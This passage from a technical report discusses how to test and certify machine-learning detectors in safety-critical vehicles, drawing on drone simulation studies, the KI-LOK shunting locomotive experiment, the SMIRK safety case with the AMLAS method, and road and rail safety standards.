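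A failure in a simulated set-up can also be a false alarm. The two timing changes disturbed the emulated drone but not the real one, because the emulator represented time inaccurately. Real flights are not perfectly reliable evidence either, since four of the 30 flights with the correct software crashed immediately for no apparent reason.

Mandrioli and colleagues recommend using set-ups that each simplify different things, even if none is as realistic as possible. This also helps engineers diagnose faults. If a fault appears in the software-in-the-loop tests but not in the hardware-in-the-loop tests, they can start with the code that only the software-in-the-loop tests run. The evidence comes from one drone with faults that the researchers chose and no neural detector, so the counts would be different for a train. But the slow clock would still go undetected in any simulator that takes its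 time from the system under test.

KI-LOK's demonstrator combines a real detector and a real checker with a modelled controller and simulated motion. A useful next step would be to run YOLOv8 on the computer intended for the locomotive, which could reveal long processing times or differences in rounding. Feeding pictures directly into that computer would still not test the camera's lens or exposure control. Engineers could point the camera at a screen to test these too, but the screen would add its own distortions, such as a narrower range of brightness than real sunlight and shadow.

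### A report that others can check

Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025) published a companion report, also titled *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, with instructions for repeating their experiments. It gives the exact revision of the drone's software and lists the hardware each set-up needs. An archive contains a file for each fault, the recorded flight data and the scripts that draw the graphs. According to the report, each of the eleven software-in-the-loop tests can take up to 12 hours.

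A report on coupled runs with a detector needs similar information, plus some that concerns pictures and probabilities. The published account of the shunting experiment is only a few pages long and is a good test of what such a report should contain:

| Item | Given for the shunting experiment | What a fuller report would add |
|---|---|---|
| versions | a fine-tuned YOLOv8, ProB and SimB | the trained network file, its size and the exact tool versions |
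| requirement | five safety properties from earlier work | their full text beside the results |
| scenes | 25% yard changes, signals visible within 10 units | the number of videos and pictures, with weather and time of day |
| run counts | 500 runs in each of six settings | confidence intervals and random seeds |
| progress | average distance travelled | the share of runs that reached the destination |
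| causes | the returning signal and false rejections | the number of dangerous runs due to each cause |
| mismatches | sampled stills, fixed detection distance | the likely effect of each on the result |

A report should state the requirement alongside the results, because a percentage of safe runs has no meaning without it. The requirement should specify units and the points between which distances are measured, as the collision at 2.06 metres shows.

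The results should also include progress, because otherwise the parked trains would have the best results. Gruteser and colleagues report the average distance and, next to it, a second percentage that they don't define. It is 0.0% for the parked trains and 82.4% for the shield alone, so it is probably the share of runs that reached the end of the route. If so, two of the 414 safe runs with the shield alone stopped early.

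The most valuable addition to the published results would be a count of the dangerous runs by cause. Replays in ProB showed that false rejections can make the train pass a signal that has returned to stop, but the results do not show how many of the 185 dangerous runs with both safeguards ended this way. If 150 did, repairing the checker would help a great deal, but if only 60 did, most of the dangerous runs had another cause.

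Traces let other people check such counts. The drone project published its simulated and real flights as traces, some with videos, and readers can replay the real flights in a version of the formal model made for this purpose. For the train, each trace should also record the picture, the detector's output and the checker's decision at every step. People outside the project need the pictures to tell a detector error from a misfiled photograph.

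Known mismatches between the simulator and reality are most useful to readers when the report says which way each one shifts the results. Placing a detection too far ahead of the train makes the train more likely to pass a signal, while a detector that takes no simulated time makes this less likely. A reader who knows both can judge whether the reported rate is probably too high or too low, even if nobody can calculate by how much.

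### From test results to a safety case

An operator who wants to run a driverless locomotive needs a safety case as well as a test report. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. SMIRK is a helpful example because Borg and colleagues published the whole argument for its detector together with the software.

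In SMIRK, a radar finds objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, a version of YOLO uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. Another program, called a safety cage, rejects inputs that do not resemble the training data. If YOLO detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the input, the car brakes fully.

The group began with the hazards. Failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also be fatal, for example if another car is close behind, and the driver cannot prevent it. On a driverless locomotive, nobody is on board to compensate for a missed signal, so missed detections would be a more serious hazard than in SMIRK.

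From the hazards, the group derived requirements for the detector. Its false negative rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres. In addition, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. The requirement on sequences is stricter than it looks. If a detector misses 7% of images and its misses are independent, the share of sequences with at most one miss is

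0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 95.8%

The detector would therefore fail. To reach 99%, it could miss at most about 3.3% of images, and fewer if its misses tend to occur in a row. A requirement of this kind would suit the shunting locomotive because it limits the runs of misses that cause a train to run past a signal.

To organise the evidence, Borg and colleagues used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It has six stages:

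1. Define the scope of the safety case and the component's role in the system.
2. Derive safety requirements for the component.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the whole.

The stages produce 34 documents and other items of evidence, even for a system that only brakes for pedestrians on rural roads. Isolated tests belong in stage 5 and coupled runs in stage 6, which requires a list of operational scenarios, the results of the integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour. The shunting hazard would go into that log, and whoever writes the argument would have to explain either how a change removed it or why the remaining risk is acceptable.

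Borg and colleagues gathered their evidence by testing scenarios on a systematic grid. They consider this a necessary starting point for a safety argument and see directed search as a complement that finds weaknesses and guides changes. This division is sensible because a grid shows which conditions the tests covered. However, the grid results don't give a failure rate unless the scenarios are weighted by how often they occur.

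Reviewers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements and the data specification. They worked individually, compared their findings in a meeting, and later checked the corrections. The inspections gave evidence on whether the requirements were right, which simulation alone cannot test. Because all the reviewers came from organisations in the project, an outside assessor might still find gaps.

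SMIRK's safety case doesn't have to show that simulator results hold on the road, because the system operates only in a simulator. The group stresses that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. A safety case for a real locomotive would have to show that the results hold outside the simulator, with evidence for all four premises about pictures, motion, scenes and the requirement.

### Road and rail standards

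The car industry has separate standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector cannot cope with low sun. ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote their paper, and was published in June 2022.

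SOTIF divides hazardous scenarios into known and unknown ones. Developers must verify that the system meets its requirements in the known scenarios. They must also search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known set, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat these steps. Directed search works well for finding unknown scenarios, but estimating the remaining risk requires real driving or random runs in which scenarios occur at realistic frequencies.

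ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor SOTIF provides a formula for how many simulated runs are enough to allow a vehicle on the road. Borg and colleagues observe that under SOTIF, each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

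Rail standards are older and more closely tied to numerical targets. EN 50126 describes how to manage safety over a system's life, and EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling systems. EN 50128 set out how to develop railway software, and EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. The approach in these standards suits programs that engineers write from a specification and can check against it, but a trained detector has no such complete specification.

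KI-LOK's design takes advantage of this difference. Gruteser and colleagues point out that developers could certify the checker with classical techniques, citing EN 50128 as an example. The same should be possible for a controller and a shield written in the B method. Certification would show that each program meets its specification, but not that the programs are safe together. In the shunting experiment, adding the checker made the shielded train less safe. The safety case would therefore also need a specification for how the checker and shield work together, and coupled runs to test it.
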